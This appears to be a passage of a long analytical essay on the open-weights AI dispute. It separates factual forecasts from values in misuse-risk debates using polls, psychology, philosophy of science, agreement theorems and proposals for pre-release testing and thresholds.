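Pollsters have asked voters directly about open weights but haven't recorded the reasons for their answers. In a YouGov survey that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute commissioned, 47% of American voters opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models and 23% supported it, according to AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*. Most also said that the potential risks of AI outweigh its benefits. A voter could oppose open models because she expects terrorists to use them, because she dislikes AI, or because she thinks nobody should take such chances with other people's lives.

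A poll of experts comes a little closer to separating forecasts from values. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) notes that respondents to a 2025 YouCongress poll were split on whether to ban future open-source models "that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction". Respondents had to assume that the models were dangerous, which left less room for different forecasts, but they still disagreed.

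The rest of their disagreement may not have been about values. Respondents could have taken "can be used" to mean anything from saving an expert an afternoon to letting a beginner start a pandemic. They could also have disagreed about whether terrorists would get the same help elsewhere, whether a ban would work, and what a government would do with the power to enforce it. A better question would state the size of the added risk and what the ban would achieve.

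### When preferences influence forecasts

Field also asked when people wanted artificial general intelligence to be built, defining it as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Respondents who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement with the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Views on the technical question of whether an off switch will work therefore varied with when people wanted the technology, which is largely a matter of preference. The obvious explanation is that people who think AI is controllable are happier to have it soon, but wanting it soon could also lead people to think it is controllable.

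People often judge a technology by how they feel about it, a tendency that the psychologists Paul Slovic and Melissa Finucane called the affect heuristic. People who like a technology tend to think its benefits are high and its risks low, and those who dislike it tend to think the reverse. In an experiment that Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues published in 2000, people read about technologies such as nuclear power. Those who learned that the benefits were large tended to lower their estimates of the risks, though they had read nothing new about the risks. In 2022 Efendić and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much larger sample and again found that information about either risks or benefits affected judgments of the other.

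Someone who loves open-source software might therefore underestimate how much an open model helps a bioterrorist, and someone who dislikes the people releasing such models might overestimate it. Commercial interests could have a similar effect, without anyone lying. In the worked example, the proponent valued openness more than the advocate did, expected less danger from it, and expected it to do more to prevent abuse. The affect heuristic would produce that combination, but so would people looking at the evidence first and then joining whichever side it supported.

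Some people don't fit the pattern. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, leans towards releasing models that he expects to help kill many people, so he evidently didn't lower his estimate of the deaths to make the conclusion more comfortable. It isn't known how many people in the dispute are like him.

### Whether people follow their group

The legal scholar Dan Kahan proposed a more social explanation, cultural cognition. He argued that people tend to adopt beliefs about risk that fit their group's values, partly because they have something to lose by disagreeing with friends and colleagues. In a 2009 study of nanotechnology, which few Americans then knew much about, he and his co-authors found that people with different cultural outlooks had similar opinions until they read balanced information about its risks and benefits. Individualists then tended to become more favourable and egalitarians less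 favourable. In a 2012 study of climate change, disagreement between cultural groups was greatest among people who knew the most science and were best with numbers.

If this applied to open weights, giving both sides the same laboratory results might make them disagree more. But later work has been mixed. Kahan and his colleagues tested the idea more directly by asking people to interpret a table of invented results, which was about whether a skin cream worked for some people and whether a gun ban reduced crime for others. People who were good with numbers read the skin-cream table more accurately, but they read the gun table more accurately mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Persson and colleagues in 2021, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand in 2023, did not confirm that people who are better with numbers are more politically biased in reading evidence. Politics may still affect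 how people read evidence, but there is less reason to think that skill with numbers strengthens the effect.

Even if group membership reliably predicted belief, there would be more than one possible explanation. Members of a group read the same websites and trust the same experts, so they may reach similar conclusions without wanting any particular answer. In the adversarial collaboration, each group would have changed its estimates substantially on learning that its own peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would assume their peers had learned something, rather than because they wanted to fit in.

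Koçak and colleagues worry that disagreements about AI that now come mainly from forecasts and causal beliefs could become conflicts of identity. This shift may be further advanced for open weights than for most other AI topics, because "open source" named a movement with its own loyalties long before anyone applied the term to AI. The people best placed to estimate the risk from open weights also belong to small communities where most members know each other's positions.

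### How much proof is enough

Values can also affect a scientific conclusion even when scientists are unbiased. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and the threshold should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought people should demand far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

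The Active Site trial, for example, found no clear benefit from models but could not rule out a large one. People who most fear needless restrictions will emphasise the first result and say that nobody has demonstrated a danger, while people who most fear a pandemic will emphasise the second and say that nobody has demonstrated safety. Both groups describe the trial correctly but disagree about who should have to prove their case. The July letter's demand for "real and demonstrated harms" puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

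Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do about it. This is a good reason to ask forecasters for numbers instead of asking whether open models are "safe". Rudner had already answered that settling on a probability also involves deciding that the evidence for it is good enough. He was right, but a forecaster who gives a range, as Righetti did for lone attackers, leaves much less room for hidden values than one who says there is no material risk.

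Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that values can enter even earlier, when researchers decide what to record as data. She described pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the chemical dioxin and disagreed about which showed tumours. Someone had to classify the borderline slides, and calling them all cancerous would risk needless regulation, while calling them all harmless would risk people's health.

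Researchers had to make similar choices in the Active Site trial, where the original analysis and the later review counted participants' choices of materials differently. They had to judge whether a person who ordered both right and wrong materials had "chosen correctly", and this affected how much of the failure people attributed to poor manual skill. Nothing suggests that anybody's values determined either count.

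This complicates the division between Δp and values in the formula. Suppose an advocate's best guess is that a release would add 0.5 percentage points of risk, but she reports 1 point to be on the safe side. If she then gives catastrophe extra weight when she decides, she has counted her caution twice. A proponent who assumes that a danger is zero until someone proves it makes the opposite mistake. Anyone comparing their forecasts should first ask both for their best guess, and then ask how much proof they would want before acting.

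### The test nobody has run

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies the swap test to open-source proponents and safety advocates. Whittlestone and Ovadya recommended something close to it in 2019, when they urged researchers to find out where openness and prudence still conflict once people better understand the risks and benefits. A direct test would be fairly cheap because it needs no laboratory and could start with a few hundred people.

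The researchers should recruit people by what they do, because choosing them for their opposing forecasts, as Rosenberg and colleagues did, would guarantee a disagreement about probabilities. For open weights, one group could be made up of developers of open models, signatories of the July letter and civil libertarians, and the other of safety researchers, including some who have stayed neutral.

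Everyone would judge the same release. Its description would need to specify what the model can do, how soon a rival will release an equally good one, and whether the question is what the developer should do or what the law should allow. Otherwise, people might disagree only because they had imagined different releases.

Participants would then give their own verdict and their best guesses for Δp and Δq. A random half would give the verdict first, and the other half would give the estimates first. If the order changed the estimates, that would suggest that people adjust their forecasts to suit their conclusions.

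Next, the researchers would ask everyone to suppose that the other group's median forecast was correct for Δp alone, for Δq alone, and for both, in random order. They would change the forecasts separately because some people may change their verdicts only when both forecasts change, as the proponent with V at 5 did in the worked example. A comparison group would answer the original question again, since some people change their answers for no particular reason.

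Some participants would refuse to accept the supposition, as Jeremy Howard did when safety researchers asked him about atom bombs. Those running the study could ask participants afterwards what probability they had used, and report separately on those who had substituted their own for the one they were given. They could also include extreme cases, because someone who would still forbid a release with a Δp of zero, or defend one with a Δp of 50%, is probably relying on something other than the risk of misuse.

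Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 of 100 open-source proponents favoured restriction when they used the safety advocates' forecasts, but only 20 of 100 safety advocates favoured release when they used the proponents' forecasts. The dispute would then be mostly about probabilities for the proponents and mostly about values for the advocates. An overall figure of 45% changing their verdicts would hide this difference, so the researchers should report results for each group, and preferably for developers and civil libertarians separately.

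The same study could test the affect heuristic. Before asking for estimates, the researchers could have half the participants read how Hugging Face used an open model to investigate a break-in after closed models had refused to help. The story contains no information about biology, so if those who read it gave lower estimates of the risk from engineered viruses than the rest, the most likely reason would be their feelings about open models.

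People may not change their minds when they said they would, so the last step should involve real evidence. Before the next large laboratory trial reports its results, each participant would write down which results would change their verdict, and in which direction. The researchers would ask them again after the trial. Suppose a proponent had said that a threefold increase in novices' success would change his mind, but criticised the trial when it found one. He might have a good objection to its methods. To find out, the researchers could ask all participants to judge the trial's design before anyone knew which side the results would favour.

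## Whether better estimates would settle the dispute

The Active Site trial gave forecasters evidence most of them had not expected. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the results and answered again.

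The median forecaster had expected 27% of the novices with models to finish the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Even so, only 26 of the 65 forecasters lowered their estimates of outbreak risk, while 30 kept theirs and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters' estimates of the chance that novices could make a virus fell by much more than this. Many evidently thought the danger depended mostly on other things. "Human-caused" included laboratory accidents, for example, and someone who expected accidents to start most outbreaks had little reason to revise their forecast after a trial of novices with chatbots.

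Parry and colleagues also asked how the forecasts would change if, in a repeat of the trial with newer models, 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. The median rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the forecast risk. If half the novices succeeded, the median was 1.3%. Most forecasters did not expect success rates that high, and their median prediction for a repeat in 2026 was that 7% of the novices with models would succeed.

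The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference, and in the second the range was much narrower. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial's result and to the forecasters' seeing each other's estimates, but the survey can't show how much each contributed. Forecasters may have moved towards the middle without learning anything about viruses. They also had no obvious stake in open weights, so they may have changed their estimates more easily than the people who signed the July letter would.

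An earlier panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute questioned for its 2025 study, put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a written test. OpenAI's o3 had already done so when the later panel gave its first estimates, yet that panel also started at 0.3%. If it had accepted the earlier panel's reasoning, it should have started near 1.5%, or a little higher, because its definition also covered outbreaks that were very costly but killed fewer people.

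This shows that passing the test did not persuade forecasters in general that the risk was 1.5%, but it does not show that anyone changed their mind, because the two panels had different people. If members of the first panel were imagining a more capable model than o3, asking people in advance what would change their minds is less reliable than it seems.

### When an agreed forecast ends the dispute

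Suppose that further research brings an open-source proponent and a safety advocate to the same forecasts. In the invented example from earlier, the advocate places no value on openness for its own sake and the proponent sets V at 12. If both accept that release would lower the probability of abused power by 0.2 percentage points, her break-even probability is 0.3% and his is 1.5%. (The forecasters' figures happen to be the same, but the two pairs have nothing to do with each other.)

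| Agreed Δp | Advocate (V = 0) | Proponent (V = 12) | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Release | Release | Over |
| 0.7% | Restrict | Release | Open |
| 2% | Restrict | Restrict | Over |

The dispute ends, without either person giving up any values, if they agree on any figure below 0.3% or above 1.5%. If they agree on a figure in between, they still disagree, but they now know that they disagree about values.

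The range is 1.2 percentage points wide because the proponent values openness 12 units more than the advocate does, and each counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units. Agreeing on a different Δq would shift the range but not narrow it. If both believed that release lowers the probability of abused power by one percentage point, the break-even probabilities would be 1.1% and 2.3%. An agreed Δp of 0.7% would then be below both, so both would favour release. Hardly anyone is researching the abuse of power, but such research could end a dispute that further research on viruses could not.

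Disagreement about the size of the catastrophe widens the range between the two break-even probabilities. If the advocate counts future generations and sets L at 12,000, her break-even probability falls to 0.025% while the proponent's stays at 1.5%. If one of them thinks the state may never forbid publication, the range has no upper limit.

More precise estimates would help settle their dispute only if they might fall outside the range. Suppose both think Δp is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.6%. Their best guess is 0.9%, so they disagree about the release, but learning which figure was right would end the dispute either way. If the two possibilities were instead 0.7% and 1.1%, their best guess would still be 0.9%, but they would disagree about the release even after learning which figure was right.

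The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected suggest that this could easily happen. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory raised the median forecast of outbreak risk by 0.4 percentage points from the first survey's 0.3%, and it rose by one point if half the novices succeeded. Even if open weights caused the entire increase, which is unlikely, both figures would fall between the break-even probabilities of 0.3% and 1.5%. Those probabilities are invented, so this is not evidence about real people, but it shows that even a startling laboratory result might not settle the dispute.

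### Why evidence should bring people together

In theory, reasonable people should not disagree about a forecast for long. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same beliefs can't "agree to disagree" about the probability of an event, even if they have seen different evidence. Suppose one person has read an alarming report on Kimi K3 and estimates the added risk at 1%, while the other has read a reassuring one and estimates it at 0.1%. If each trusts the other's reasoning, the second will infer from the first's figure that she has seen something worrying, and raise his own. She will then infer from his new figure how strong his evidence is, and adjust hers. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that if the two keep announcing revised estimates, they will reach the same one in a finite number of steps without showing each other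 the reports, provided there are only finitely many things either could have learned.

Aumann's agreement theorem requires two people to share a prior, meaning they would have agreed if they had seen the same evidence. It also requires their estimates to be common knowledge, so that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. People who argue about AI don't share a prior. The two groups in the 2024 adversarial collaboration, for instance, began with different assumptions about how fast the world changes. Many people on each side also suspect the other of skewing its forecasts to suit its financial interests, so they don't treat those forecasts as honest reports of evidence.

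In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a theorem about two people who may start with different priors but update their beliefs by the rules of probability as they watch the same series of events. If neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, their predictions will almost certainly merge eventually. But the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, which is a serious problem when they are predicting a rare event.

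Suppose an advocate puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 1%, as if she had watched for 100 years and seen one, and a proponent puts it at 0.1%, as if he had watched for 1,000 years and seen one. The table shows how the standard formula for learning a constant risk would change their estimates.

| What happens | Advocate | Proponent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% | 0.1% |
| Ten years without an epidemic | 0.91% | 0.099% |
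| A hundred years without an epidemic | 0.5% | 0.091% |
| One epidemic in ten years | 1.8% | 0.2% |

After a decade without an epidemic, the two still disagree almost as much as before. An epidemic would raise both estimates, but hers would still be nine times his. The actual risk also changes as models improve, so a decade of experience with old models provides little evidence about new ones.

People therefore rely on more common events, such as novices' successes in a laboratory. Opinions about those can converge quickly, and a few more trials the size of Active Site's would probably end most arguments about what novices can do with a given model. But nobody can observe often enough how a change in novices' abilities affects the number of deaths, and the forecasters' estimates of that effect varied widely.

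Whether the two sides converge also depends on whom they trust. Suppose a safety advocate and an open-source proponent both think there is an even chance that a model would substantially help an attacker, and a government laboratory then reports that it would. Both think the laboratory would report this 90% of the time if it were true. The advocate thinks it would report this only 10% of the time if it were false, so she raises her probability to 90%. The proponent thinks the laboratory wants to justify restrictions and would report this 80% of the time even if it were false, so he raises his only to 53%. They agreed before the report and now disagree, although neither has made a mistake.

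If the proponent knew exactly how biased the laboratory was, many independent reports would eventually persuade him too. But the economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2016 that people who are unsure how to interpret their evidence may still disagree after an unlimited amount of it.

Track records could help people decide whom to trust, but so far they favour neither side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters did better at predicting the Active Site trial. The median superforecaster predicted that 16% of novices with AI models would succeed, while the median virologist predicted 40%. But the groups were small, and Parry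 and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about who forecasts better.

The last obstacle is that the two sides have not agreed on a test. Evidence can bring their views closer only if both sides consider it relevant, and the adversarial collaboration showed how hard it is to find a question whose answer would change minds on both sides.

### Whether more science can make things worse

The policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argues in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that research often prolongs political disputes because it produces so many facts that each side can assemble a sound case from them. He calls this an "excess of objectivity". It can happen even when everyone is honest and the science is good. A complex problem involves more facts than anyone can take into account, so people have to select some, and their values influence which ones seem important.

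One of his examples is a proposed experiment to measure ocean warming by timing sound waves sent across the ocean. Biologists feared that the noise would harm whales. The National Research Council studied the question and could neither confirm nor rule out the harm. The oceanographers took this as permission to go ahead, and the biologists took it as support for their objections.

Similarly, two careful studies of novices that appeared in February 2026 had different results. Zhang and colleagues found large gains on computer tasks, while Hong and colleagues found no clear gain in the laboratory. A safety advocate can accurately cite the first study, and an open-source proponent the second.

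Sarewitz thinks that uncertainty grows with the stakes, because a bigger controversy brings in more institutions and disciplines. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the American government planned to bury nuclear waste, scientists working for the responsible department estimated for over a decade that between 0.1 and 1 millimetre of water a year seeped through the rock, which was low enough to meet the safety standard. Under pressure from critics, the department dug a tunnel to the planned storage depth. Water there contained traces of Cold War bomb tests, so it had travelled 300 metres down in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then estimated the flow at between 1 and 30 millimetres a year, and attempts to repeat the tunnel analysis gave inconsistent results.

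He proposes settling the conflict of values through politics first and bringing in the science afterwards. He compares environmental disputes with the American presidential election of 2000, which depended on who had more votes in Florida. Experts could not settle this just by counting, even though the answer was a whole number. The official margin was 537 votes, and machines had failed to count more than 175,000 ballots. An unofficial recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rules for a valid ballot. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and most people accepted the result because they accepted the procedure, although they never agreed on the true count.

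In *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, Lövbrand and Öberg (2005) shared most of Sarewitz's views and agreed that policy makers should stop waiting for science to tell them what to do. But they objected that, after showing how thoroughly values and facts are mixed, he proposes to deal with the values first and the facts later, as though people could separate them. They would prefer scientists to discuss openly how provisional their advice is.

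In *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg*, Sarewitz and Pielke (2005) did not deny the mixing, but replied that contentious policies have never been adopted because people shared a philosophy of knowledge. They argued that such policies are adopted when one side becomes powerful enough to impose its view, or when somebody finds an option that both sides prefer to continuing the fight. This is a fair description of politics, but it does not quite answer the objection.

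Sarewitz's evidence also supports him less than he suggests. Research at Yucca Mountain increased uncertainty because the earlier estimates had been too confident, and people deciding where to put nuclear waste were better off knowing that. The forecasters in the biology survey became less divided, though they were not fighting over a policy. Courts have the recognised authority to end an election dispute, but no court has that authority over both Anthropic and Moonshot.

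Sarewitz's advice to settle values first could also waste a great deal of effort in the dispute over open weights. In the invented example, if both sides found that Δp was 0.1%, they would agree to the release without discussing how much openness is worth. They would need to settle their values only if the agreed figure fell between their break-even probabilities. Until they have a rough estimate, they can't know whether they need the harder argument about values. Once the estimate is inside that range and unlikely to leave it, Sarewitz is right that asking for more studies only postpones the decision.

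### Testing before release

People can often agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements", and testing models for dangerous capabilities looks like a promising one. In the July post that Anthropic published, Amodei wrote that questions such as whether attackers or defenders gain more should be "empirically answered by rigorous pre-release testing". The signatories of the letter that Microsoft published also praise "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". But Amodei wants the tests done before a model is released, while the signatories say openness makes this evaluation possible, because many people can examine a model once they have its weights.

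For an open-weight model, it is crucial that testing come before release. In a 2026 post for METR, which evaluates AI models, an organiser of the Active Site trial proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the company can then tighten its safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. The organiser notes that this reasoning fails for a release that nobody can reverse.

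A thorough trial also takes much longer than developers now wait before releasing a model's weights. Active Site's trial took four people over a year to set up and run. Its laboratory phase alone lasted eight weeks, during which companies launched four new frontier models. Moonshot, by contrast, released the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after unveiling the model. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since the trial's $1.9 million is little for a company that can train a frontier model.

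A developer could sell access to a new model at once and publish the weights only after a trial, which would not require either side to change its view of liberty or catastrophe. Open-source advocates would get the weights a few months late, and safety advocates would get the evidence while it could still affect the decision to publish.

In August, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that a new federal review of frontier models would exempt open-weight models made by American companies. The review was supposed to be voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish its framework. The exemption may help American developers compete with Chinese ones, but it is hard to defend on safety grounds because nobody can recall the exempted models, whereas developers can still repair the models the review covers.

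The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a more ambitious bargain. The leading American AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The institute would give this protection only to companies that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. Open-source developers could then count on regular releases, and safety advocates would get tests before each one. This is the sort of option that Sarewitz and Pielke had in mind. However, it would not bind Moonshot, and people would still argue about what counts as passing.

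### Removing dangerous training data

Developers can also make a model less dangerous before they release it. On 24 October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the ability of its new Kimi K3.1 Pro to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). It had removed hacking material from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

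This is an attractive compromise because everyone can still download the model, run it privately and modify it. It would also be acceptable to many people who, like Stallman, object to limits on what users may do with a program.

But K3, its predecessor, had scored 33%. K3.1 Pro is somewhat safer than the model Moonshot could have released, but far better at hacking than the model people could already download. Whether 81% is a responsible figure depends on which comparison one makes and how much danger one will accept for a more useful model.

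The method has other limits. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Leaving material out of later training could limit what Moonshot added, but it would not remove what the base had learned. Someone with the weights could also train the model on hacking material, although this takes more data and skill than training it to stop refusing.

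Removing the data also hurts defenders, who need to know how an attack works in order to stop it. In biology the same method would do less harm, because few people need a chatbot's help with dangerous viruses. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on new training methods as another possible way to make open models safer. If such methods worked well, Δp could fall below the advocate's break-even probability, and the two sides could stop arguing about values because their values would no longer affect the decision.

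### Setting the threshold in advance

A test helps only if people know what they will do about the result. The METR post recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and think beforehand about which results should trigger them. A threshold that both sides accept in advance is harder to reinterpret if either side dislikes the result.

The two sides may find it easier to agree on a threshold while they still disagree about the facts. Suppose the advocate thinks Δp is 1%, the proponent thinks it is 0.1%, and somebody proposes to restrict any model whose measured Δp is above 0.5%. Each expects the measurement to fall on their side of the threshold, so both might sign. The result will disappoint one of them, and the agreement will last only if that person can't easily withdraw.

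But nobody can measure Δp directly, so the threshold would have to refer to something like novices' success in a laboratory, and choosing it would again require a value judgment. Suppose both people accept the forecasters' estimates and, for simplicity, attribute the whole increase to open weights. If 25% of novices succeed, the added risk is 0.4 percentage points, which is above the advocate's break-even probability of 0.3%, so she would set the threshold below 25%. If 50% succeed, the added risk is one percentage point, which is still below the proponent's 1.5%, so he would set it above 50%. They could end up arguing about laboratory statistics when they actually disagree about how much openness is worth.

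The two sides could compromise on a threshold between the ones they prefer, as people do over wages or speed limits. Neither side would consider 35% ideal, but both might prefer it to having no rule. It would help to admit that the number is a compromise, because presenting it as scientific invites the other side to attack the science.

Any threshold also depends on what the test measures. If regulators in early 2025 had decided to restrict releases once AI matched top virologists on a written test, the rule would have taken effect within months. The laboratory trial that summer found much less uplift than most forecasters expected. A threshold based on trials with novices could instead take effect too late, since people with some training can probably make use of a model's help before novices can. Trials with experts would give an earlier warning but, according to the METR post, would probably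 be considerably harder to run.

A rule must also cover test results as unclear as Active Site's. *Beyond the Binary* proposes opening advanced models only when there is "credible evidence" that people can mitigate the risks, so such a result might not be enough to permit a release. The signatories of the July letter want protections tied to demonstrated harms, so they would not consider the same result grounds for blocking a release. Both sides could accept mandatory testing and still disagree about whether to release a model when the test is inconclusive.

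### Choosing who runs the test

Moonshot tested K3.1 Pro itself. As Maier pointed out, nobody outside the company could check its figures until it published the weights on 4 November. By then, outside checks could no longer affect the release. Outsiders still can't check the 90.5% unless Moonshot gives them the version it tested before removing the data. Moonshot had little reason to invent a high score for its own model's hacking ability, but a company that wants to release a model has a strong reason to choose a lenient test.

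Common standards would reduce this problem. *Beyond the Binary* found none in 2025, and warned that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release openly. A test that every developer had to pass would prevent that, but most of the organisations with enough expertise to design one are AI companies, their contractors or governments.

After the June order against Fable and Mythos, open-source proponents have good reason to be wary of a government tester, which could use a safety test to delay a company it disliked. Those who object to unchecked power itself would want courts or another body to be able to overrule the tester.

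One way to limit the tester's power is to separate measuring from deciding. A laboratory would report how many more novices succeeded with the model, and elected officials would decide how many were too many. Heather Douglas rejects such a strict division. According to *The Myth of Objective Scientists*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, she thinks scientists carry such authority that they should consider the consequences for society when their evidence is uncertain, and help to guide important decisions. The reviewer objects that this would politicise science even further.

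Douglas is right that testers can't avoid every judgment, but for open weights the reviewer's worry is more pressing. If the testers also recommended whether to release the model, anyone who disliked the recommendation could dismiss the measurements too. The two sides could leave less room for bias by each nominating some of the testers and agreeing on the design before anyone tried the model. Both would then believe the resulting number, and the decision would pass to officials whom only some of the affected people had elected.
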